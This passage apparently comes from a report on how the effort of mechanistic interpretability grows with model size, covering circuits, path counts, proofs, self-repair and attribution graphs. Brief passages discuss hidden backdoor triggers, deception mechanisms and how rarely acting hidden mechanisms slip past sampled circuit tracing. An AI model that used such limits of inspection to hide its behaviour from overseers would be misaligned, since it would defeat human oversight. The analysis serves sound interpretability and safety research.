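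The researchers also tried to find the skills by taking 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose loss depended on the parameters in a similar way. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. But they had to set the number of groups themselves, as with the size of a dictionary. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory typically treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

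### Who decides what counts as one behaviour?

The greater-than circuit shows how hard it can be to tell where one behaviour ends and another begins. Hanna and colleagues tried it on other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges, but only 67.8% on a rising list of years until they added another MLP and two heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given a war that ended in 1732 and asked when it started, the model still predicts a later year. It is unclear whether years, prices and this mistake should count as one behaviour or three.

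The number of distinct behaviours may depend partly on how the researcher groups examples into tasks. Circuit studies usually begin with a dataset of examples for one task and look for a single circuit that handles all of them. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The search returned one circuit that did well on both, with a faithfulness of 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for the boxes. Circuits found from either task alone failed on the other. In the combined circuit, 55% of the connections came only from the box circuit and 15% only from the addition circuit. A researcher who assumed the dataset contained a single task would have counted one behaviour instead of two.

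The opposite mistake is also possible. The team made variants of four standard tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with three people instead of two, or with letters in place of names. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs worked both ways, so the indirect-object task may involve several mechanisms even though it is a single entry on a list of behaviours.

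As a remedy, the team clustered examples by which connections mattered for each, then searched for a circuit in every cluster. With GPT-2 small, a dataset of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences split into seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. Within a single task, however, their automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters produced too many, so they set the number to match the variants they had written. For pairs of variants where at least one circuit transferred, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The method can show that a task contains several mechanisms, but it doesn't give an objective count.

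### Does every circuit cost the same?

If circuits share parts, the second one should take less effort to work out than the first. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads about several coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the text and copy it. The main difference is that in the colour task, other heads point towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong name.

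The team confirmed the similarity by changing four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the indirect-object one, which raised accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%. The greater-than circuit, by contrast, shares essentially no heads or roles with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

Later studies also found overlap, though not everywhere. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of certain important components, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared 200 circuits for individual facts in GPT-2 Large, found that they overlap more than chance would predict, and suggested using known circuits as starting points for new ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming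 either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

Shared heads may save less work than these figures suggest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found that removing the circuit for one task usually hurt another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The shared heads may be ones that many tasks need, in which case explaining them doesn't explain what is special about each task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but varied more between examples of the same task. A head can also do different things in different circuits. The inhibition heads from the indirect-object circuit are also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and don't help.

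As with stored facts, reuse doesn't change the growth factor if it reduces effort by the same proportion in both models. It lowers the scaling exponent only if the familiar share keeps rising as researchers explain more circuits. Suppose the effort needed to explain the k-th circuit fell in proportion to 1/√k. Total effort would then grow as the square root of the number of behaviours, so 8,065 times as many behaviours would take only 90 times the effort. Comparisons between a few tasks can't show whether this happens.

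Explanations might also carry over from small models to large ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models with at least 160 million parameters performed the indirect-object task with largely the same algorithm, although the smallest of these did not use duplicate-token heads. The heads doing a particular job sometimes changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same. All the models came from one family and the tasks were easy enough for small models, so the researchers caution that results may differ on harder tasks. Other researchers have traced a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model.

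This kind of transfer saves little work if the number of behaviours grows with parameters. Even if all the explanations from GPT-2 small carried over without further work, they would cover only one in 8,065 of the frontier model's behaviours. Studying intermediate models would help researchers learn what to look for, but they would still have to explain each new behaviour once.

Circuits also grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of parts in a circuit, depending on the task. A correlation doesn't show how steep the growth is. If the effort per circuit doubled with every tenfold increase in parameters, each circuit in the illustrative frontier model would take 15 times as much effort as one in GPT-2 small. With 8,065 times as many behaviours, the total effort would be about 121,000 times as great.

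Complex behaviours could take even more effort to interpret. Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models, and that people might need automated help to understand them. They also say such behaviours may have no simple description.

### Rare and unlisted behaviours

The quantization model implies a very long tail of rare skills. Suppose each skill takes 1,000 parameters, so the illustrative frontier model has a billion skills and GPT-2 small has 124,000. If researchers start with the most common skills and spend a day explaining each, the theory gives the following coverage for the frontier model. The first column of percentages uses the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured from the loss. The second uses 0.24, which they got from the sizes of their token groups.

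| Skills explained | Share of skill use covered, α = 0.083 | Share covered, α = 0.24 | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 84% | 4 |
| 1 million | 84% | 97% | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 4 million |

With the lower α, explaining the most common 0.1% of skills would cover 84% of skill use, but explaining the rest would take almost all of the 4 million researcher-years. The researchers estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the higher α, so the data barely constrain how long the tail of rare skills is. Even GPT-2 small would take about 500 researcher-years on these assumptions, well above the 10 to 100 assumed for the baseline.

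Most of the rare behaviours would probably take less than a day of work each, since each fact is a separate skill in the theory and many facts may share a mechanism. The rare behaviours that take a lot of work would be those with their own mechanism, and nobody knows how many there are.

Some behaviours, such as a hidden response to a secret phrase, won't be on the list, because researchers usually need examples of a behaviour to find its circuit.

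Circuits can reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. Gao and colleagues studied how one sparse model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two, and found that it averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

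In sparse models, it might be possible to find circuits without starting from a task, by following the connections between parts. The team is optimistic about finding the quotation-mark circuit this way, because its four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the description leaves out add 1,217, so the team thinks this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

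The same researchers suggest training a sparse counterpart of a frontier model only for a narrow but important area, such as deception or refusing requests. The list of behaviours could then be the same length for a small model and a large one, so total effort would grow only as much as the effort per circuit, which is a factor of 15 in the example above. However, an explanation of deception, for example, would cover only deception that resembles the examples in the training data.

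## What if effort grows with depth and interactions between layers?

The estimates so far multiply the number of parameters, features or behaviours by the work each one takes. They leave out most of the work of tracing how a model's parts affect each other, and that work could grow much faster than the number of parts.

Later parts of a transformer read what earlier parts wrote to the residual stream, which researchers call composition. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, for example, induction heads rely on information that previous-token heads wrote in earlier layers. Someone who studied an induction head alone could see where it attends, but to explain why, they would also have to explain the previous-token heads.

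### Layers, pairs and paths

How much work composition adds depends on whether researchers have to examine each layer, each pair of heads, or each complete path through the model. The counts below ignore the MLPs, so the real numbers of pairs and paths are higher.

A head can only read from heads in earlier layers, so a pair consists of two heads in different layers. In GPT-2 small, there are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 layers and 12 × 12 ways to choose a head in each:

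66 × 144 = 9,504 pairs

The same calculation for the illustrative frontier model gives 4,950 × 10,000, or 49.5 million.

A complete path runs from the initial token representation to the output. At each layer, it either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer by staying in the residual stream. GPT-2 small therefore offers 13 options at each of its 12 layers, and in general

number of paths = (heads per layer + 1)^layers

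| What researchers go through | GPT-2 small | Illustrative frontier model | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 49.5 million | 5,200 |
| Complete paths | 2.3 × 10^13 | about 10^200 | about 10^187 |

Counting layers makes sense if a researcher can explain what each layer adds to the residual stream separately, taking the layer's input as given. With a baseline of 10 to 100 researcher-years, the frontier model would then take 83 to 830. But this works best if later layers build on what earlier ones write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in seven families of open models by measuring the cosine similarity between the contributions of different layers. It is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.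 In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it averaged about −0.2 between a layer and the next, so each layer partly reverses the one before. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

A description of one layer's output would therefore include content that the next layer removes. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so a layer of a newer model may take more work to interpret than a layer of GPT-2 small, which would raise the growth factor above 8.3.

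Counting pairs assumes that researchers check every direct connection between two heads, and that a longer chain takes no extra work once they understand its links. At five minutes per pair, GPT-2 small would take 0.4 researcher-years and the frontier model about 2,060. The number of pairs has little to do with the number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 23 times as many parameters as Mistral Large but only 12% more pairs.

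Counting paths assumes that each path needs its own explanation, because what a head contributes may depend on everything before and after it. Doubling the number of layers squares the number of paths, so no fixed scaling exponent can describe the growth. Even for GPT-2 small, spending one second on each path would take 3.2 million researcher-years. Researchers have explained parts of that model in far less time, so they can't be working path by path. The count applies to an exhaustive check, such as one meant to guarantee that no path in the model does something harmful.

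### Going through every case

The same explosion occurs when researchers explain a network by going through every case it distinguishes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and output zero for a negative one (off). Across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. Such a set of inputs is called a linear region. ARC explained its smallest AlgZoo example region by region.

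A toy network shows how quickly the regions multiply. Each layer has two ReLU neurons and computes

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer has two linear regions. Feeding the result into an identical layer produces four regions, a third layer produces eight, and k layers produce 2^k. Each layer adds only six numbers, or 96 bits at 16 bits per number. An explanation that uses one bit per region becomes longer than the weights at ten layers, where it takes 1,024 bits and the weights take 960. At 20 layers, the explanation takes about a million bits and the weights take 1,920.

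For this reason, ARC would not accept a region-by-region account of a much deeper network as full understanding. Under surprise accounting, a full understanding can't take more bits than the weights.

Still, one sentence explains the toy network: each layer folds the line in half. There are too many regions to go through one at a time, but if a network has a regular structure, finding it can give a short explanation. Nobody has found a complete explanation of this kind for the AlgZoo network with 432 parameters. GPT-2 small has no exact linear regions because it uses smooth neurons instead of ReLUs, but that probably doesn't make a case-by-case account of it any shorter.

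### What a proof gains from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much a structural explanation shortens exhaustive checking. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

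The team found that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by one, its share of attention rises about 3.4-fold relative to the others. They used this to design 102 ways of proving that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each proof is mostly a calculation on the model's weights, so they measured its length in arithmetic operations.

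| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound wrong attention and the harm it does separately | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof uses the fact that if the model finds the maximum when the other numbers are all 5 and when they are all 9, it will also find it when they are a mixture of fives and nines. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter. The shortest proof first limits how much attention can go to the wrong numbers, then assumes that all of it goes to the most harmful one, even if these two worst cases never occur together.

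The models are the same in all these proofs, so their accuracy doesn't change. The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

The leftover errors also compound. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by the same team, gives an example in which the proof has to bound the largest difference between entries in a row of a product of several matrices. The true value is about 1.8, but a bound computed step by step from the separate matrices is about 97.

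This happened in models with a single layer. The slides list suppressing an exponential dependence on the number of layers as an open problem. The first test case is induction heads, because they need two layers. If the overestimate only doubled with each layer, it would reach a factor of about 4,100 in GPT-2 small and 10^30 in the illustrative frontier model. The team suggests that fine-tuning the model, sampling, or heuristic arguments like ARC's might handle the unexplained noise, but sampling and heuristic arguments would give up the strict guarantee.

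### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Before people can explain a circuit, they have to find its parts, by hand or with software. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how long this can take in the worst case, treating the individual neurons of an MLP as the parts. One task was to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network for one input.

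They proved that this task is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly solves every large case of such a problem, and most think none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the task belongs to a class that is probably even harder. Accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest doesn't help in the worst case.

Even a shallow network has an enormous number of possible combinations of neurons, so depth can't be the only source of the difficulty.

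Trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find than worst-case results suggest, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also found that one kind of circuit, the quasi-minimal circuit, is easier to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may also contain neurons that contribute nothing. They think a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, works as well as it does because it is suited to finding such circuits.

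*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calculates how many checks different guarantees require. Each check tests whether a candidate circuit still behaves like the model. The table applies the paper's formulas to attention heads, ignoring constant factors, and adds a brute-force search over all sets of heads.

| Guarantee | Checks for n heads | GPT-2 small | Illustrative frontier model | Growth factor |
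|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one head is essential | log₂ n | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| No single head is superfluous | n² | 20,736 | 100 million | 4,800 |
| No set of heads is superfluous, testing every set | 2^n | about 10^43 | about 10^3010 | about 10^2967 |

A toy example shows why testing heads one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a circuit has three parts. One outputs the right answer, and the other two output irrelevant signals that cancel each other out. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so all three look essential. But if the two cancelling parts are removed together, the remaining part still outputs the right answer.

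This problem arises only because adding parts to a working circuit can break it. If it never could, the n² search would also rule out superfluous sets of parts. Hadad and colleagues developed faster ways to get stronger guarantees, partly by looking for small sets of parts whose removal blocks the behaviour. They tested their methods on image models, where each check can take a lot of computation because it covers a continuous range of inputs. In language models, some parts do counteract others, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

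### Parts that compensate for each other

Testing one part at a time also fails when another part takes over its role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads on ordinary text:

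self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

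Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Researchers would therefore find no backup head responsible for that part of the effect.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small really do act as backups, and they show how badly testing one part at a time can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that removing only the three main name movers does little damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also removed the eight known backups, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in every single-part measurement on the intact model.

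Their remedy is to measure each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and to look for heads that matter more when the main heads are gone. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of heads. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, a researcher has to know the main heads first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

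Backups are one example of a more general problem with activation patching, which swaps in activations from a different prompt. Researchers can put one altered part into an otherwise normal run, or one normal part into an otherwise altered run. If parts didn't interact, both directions would give the same scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures the correlation between the two directions' rankings of attention heads, where 1 means they agree completely.

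The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differ by one word. In GPT-2 small, it fell to about 0.51 on the greater-than task and on indirect-object sentences with less similar prompts. In larger models, it was as low as 0.15 on the indirect-object task (GPT-2 Medium) and 0.10 on the greater-than task (GPT-2 XL). Interactions may therefore matter more in larger models, but a few models and two tasks are too little evidence to establish a growth rate.

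When researchers patch several parts of a model at once, every pair, group of three, or larger group of those parts can interact. In one test, removing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing only the 26 in the indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found no noticeable interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from readable programs, so a method that works on such models may fail on trained ones.

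*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that accounts for interactions between heads without testing every set of them. It patches whole sets of heads together and can hold some later heads at their original values so that these can't compensate. The method starts with large sets, identifies which heads tend to belong to sets with strong effects, and gradually shrinks the sets. On GPT-2 small, the backup name movers looked more important than the main ones when interactions were ignored, scoring 0.74 against 0.14. Accounting for interactions reversed the order, with the main name movers scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

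The number of model runs doesn't depend on the number of candidate heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing each head separately. On smaller models, training was slower than separate tests. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, the default version did only about as well as separate tests, and tuning it for each task helped somewhat.

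Finding the important heads may therefore not require a search that grows rapidly with model size, but no one has tested whether the same number of runs would be enough for a model with 10,000 heads. The method also only ranks the heads, so someone still has to work out what they do together.

### How many of the possible paths matter?

The path count includes every chain, but a trained model may use very few of them. The indirect-object circuit contains 26 heads, less than a fifth of those in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one layer typically affected only a few later layers, so the layers are loosely coupled despite the Hydra effect. The reversals that Patrawala and colleagues measured occur mostly between neighbouring layers.

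If only heads in neighbouring layers interacted, GPT-2 small would have 1,584 relevant pairs and the illustrative frontier model would have 990,000. The growth factor would fall from 5,200 to 625. This assumption is too optimistic as a general rule, because the residual stream also lets heads interact across layers that are further apart, and the indirect-object circuit depends on these interactions.

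Some of the apparent sparsity comes from how researchers look for circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) describes circuits as sparse parts of a model's computation, and a method that searches for a sparse circuit will return one. The evidence also usually concerns one behaviour at a time, and thousands of behaviours together may use many paths even if each uses few.

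Ruling out hidden behaviour would also mean checking paths that carry almost nothing on the prompts at hand, since another prompt might activate them.

### Shortening the chains

Some chains are long only because several layers repeat the same step. Researchers can shorten them with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP with a set of sparse features that approximate its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

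approximate MLP output at a layer = contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared using a separate transcoder for each layer with using a cross-layer transcoder, on a small 18-layer model. They built attribution graphs from the features and measured the average number of steps from input to output, giving more weight to influential paths. The average was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

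For the analogy prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the graph made with separate transcoders contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret the same thing seven times, and one missing feature is less likely to break the chain.

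However, the short chain may not match the model's own computation. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If it also happens in the model, the simpler explanation is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

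Errors also accumulate with depth here. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the effects in their approximation resembled those in the real model one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts when the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced its MLPs.

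Cross-layer transcoders also replace part of the work of tracing interactions with computation. Every feature needs a separate set of output weights for each layer it can write to. A 12-layer model has 78 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 100-layer model has 5,050, about 65 times as many.

### Effective depth

If a model has 100 layers but the chains that matter have only three steps, a researcher has to follow three steps. The relevant quantity is then the effective depth of a circuit, meaning the number of successive steps on its important paths, and not the number of layers. We can see how much it matters by sorting the possible paths by the number of heads they go through. A path through d heads uses d of the model's layers and one head in each:

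paths through d heads = (ways to choose d layers) × (heads per layer)^d

| Heads on the path | GPT-2 small | Illustrative frontier model | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 10,000 | 69 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 49.5 million | 5,200 |
| 3 | 380,160 | 162 billion | 425,000 |
| 4 | 10.3 million | 392 trillion | 38 million |

Each additional step multiplies the growth factor by 75 to 90. This factor is based on possible paths, but a researcher who works backwards from an output follows only the important ones. If five earlier parts matter at each step, there are 25 paths to follow after two steps, 625 after four and almost 10 million after ten. The number of layers affects this count only by limiting how long a path can get.

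The average of 2.3 steps that Ameisen and colleagues measured would make such work manageable, but it leaves out much of what attention does. Their graphs take each head's attention pattern as given, so they don't show why a head moved information from one place to another. A single step can also combine many routes through several attention layers. A complete explanation would have to cover both the attention patterns and these routes.

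The figure also comes from one model, so it can't show how effective depth grows with size. Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia models with 12 to 32 layers that shared an algorithm for the indirect-object task, so these models presumably take the same number of steps on that one task. But a larger model could use its extra layers for harder tasks that need longer chains of steps.

A small increase in effective depth would make an exhaustive search much larger. If the important chains had two heads in GPT-2 small and three in the illustrative frontier model, the number of candidate paths would rise from 9,504 to 162 billion. That is a factor of 17 million, compared with 5,200 if the chains had two heads in both models.

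## Is the unit one explained output or the whole model?

Explaining why a model gave one particular answer is a much smaller job than explaining the whole model. On any one prompt, most features are inactive and most of the possible paths contribute nothing. The two costs are easy to confuse, because a laboratory that explains an answer from a frontier model in an afternoon may seem close to explaining the model. The link between them is

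whole-model effort = number of outputs to explain × hours per output

The hours per output may hardly grow with model size, but the number of outputs can be enormous.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a detailed method for explaining single outputs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

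The method starts with a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, an average of 235 of which are active per token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Researchers then adapt the replacement model to the prompt. They add back whatever the features miss, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from Haiku's own run. The adapted version gives exactly the same output as Haiku. Because attention and rescaling are now fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

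influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. An attribution graph shows all these influences as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes it to the parts that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually keep about a tenth of the nodes and a 500th of the arrows, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They tried several settings on a prompt about an acronym and scored the graph's completeness, meaning how much of the important input comes from the features still in it. With 55 nodes, the graph scored 0.70. Raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes, more than four times as many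 to read.

Next, researchers read texts that activate the remaining features, then group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to activate "say Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

All of this describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer in a different way from Haiku, so the last step is to intervene on Haiku itself. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result from the same swap in Gemma 2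 2B, a small open model.

### How long it takes and how often it works

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours even for prompts with only tens of words.

The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then they revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

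Many failures come from what the method leaves out. One prompt asked in what year World War II ended and offered three options. The graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. The graphs also omit features that are inactive because other features suppressed them.

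Estimates of the time needed have hardly changed since. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for annotating a graph by hand, but takes that figure from Anthropic's paper. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) gives about two hours for an experienced researcher.

Patel and colleagues had a language model do the grouping instead, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, their system found the intermediate step, such as Texas, 97 times. They chose prompts whose mechanism was already known, so this result doesn't show that the success rate has risen from a quarter to 97%. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

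They also tried the system on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A second language model picked 10 of the graphs for people to review, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so this test doesn't give a success rate for ordinary prompts either.

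### What makes an output expensive to explain?

Longer prompts have more active features because each token has its own. At 235 per token, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 active features and about 11 million possible arrows between them, while a 2,000-token prompt has 470,000 features and about 110 billion possible arrows. Reading time doesn't have to grow this fast, because researchers can start from the output and follow only the strongest influences.

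Effort also grows with the length of the answer, because an attribution graph explains only one output token. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 2,000-token answer would take three researcher-years. In practice, researchers choose a few decisive tokens, but choosing them is harder when a model reasons at length before it answers. Each reasoning step adds groups to identify and interventions to run.

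The total number of parameters does not directly affect the size of the graph. If Haiku's dictionary had 300 million features instead of 30 million, but only 235 were still active per token, the graph would be no larger.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its method needs no replacement model. It works backwards through the attention heads and finds the signals from earlier parts of the model that made each head attend where it did. For indirect-object sentences, the average circuit had 85 nodes in GPT-2 small and 87 in Gemma 2 2B, which has at least 16 times as many parameters. For a task about gendered pronouns, the circuit had 27 nodes in GPT-2 small and only 8 in Gemma 2 2B.

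The parts of a larger model's circuit may still be harder to understand. An automated system found a description that passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Two models from different families can't establish a trend, but if the trend is real, the time per node would rise with model size.

The number of active features is also partly the researchers' choice. Anthropic aimed for the low hundreds because that gave readable graphs. On its 18-layer research model, 88 active features per token left an error of 11.5%. Haiku used 235, and its error was still almost twice as large. Keeping graphs equally readable may therefore mean explaining less of what a larger model does.

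The compute required rises with the number of parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, partly because the larger transcoder would have more features and train on more text. A laboratory trains the transcoder once per model and can then use it for any number of prompts.

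A growth factor near 1 for human effort is therefore plausible for a short prompt of fixed difficulty. Explaining an answer from the illustrative frontier model might take the same three hours as explaining one from Haiku.

### What a sample of prompts can rule out

At three hours each, explaining 10,000 prompts takes 30,000 hours, or 15 researcher-years, which one laboratory could do. A billion prompts would take 1.5 million researcher-years.

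Suppose researchers draw the 10,000 prompts at random from everything users ask, explain all of them, and never see a certain mechanism, such as one for deceiving the user. If the mechanism acts on a share p of all prompts, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

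For 10,000 prompts, the limit is 0.03%. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, the mechanism could still act on 300,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require explaining 3 million prompts, which would take 4,500 researcher-years.

The calculation assumes that every explanation would reveal the mechanism if it were present. If an explanation reveals it only with probability q, the limit becomes 3 / (n × q).

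| Chance of seeing the mechanism when it acts | Share of prompts it could still act on |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 3% |

The second row applies if three-quarters of the explanations fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The 10,000 attempts then count as only 2,500, and getting back to 0.03% would take 40,000 attempts, or 60 researcher-years.

But the failures are not random, because circuit tracing tends to fail when the answer depends on attention, unusual text or suppressed features. A mechanism that relies on any of these might be at work in all 7,500 failed cases, so the sample is compatible with a mechanism that acts on about three-quarters of all prompts.

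These limits depend on where the prompts come from, not on the size of the model. Someone trying to make a model misbehave doesn't pick prompts at random, and a sample of last year's prompts may not represent what people ask next year.

### Can explanations of single prompts add up?

Researchers wouldn't need to explain a billion prompts if the same mechanisms kept recurring. They could explain each mechanism once, recognise it when it came up again, and stop when further prompts revealed no new mechanisms.

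A mechanism is hard to recognise from one graph to the next, because two graphs can show it without sharing a feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower features for different contexts.

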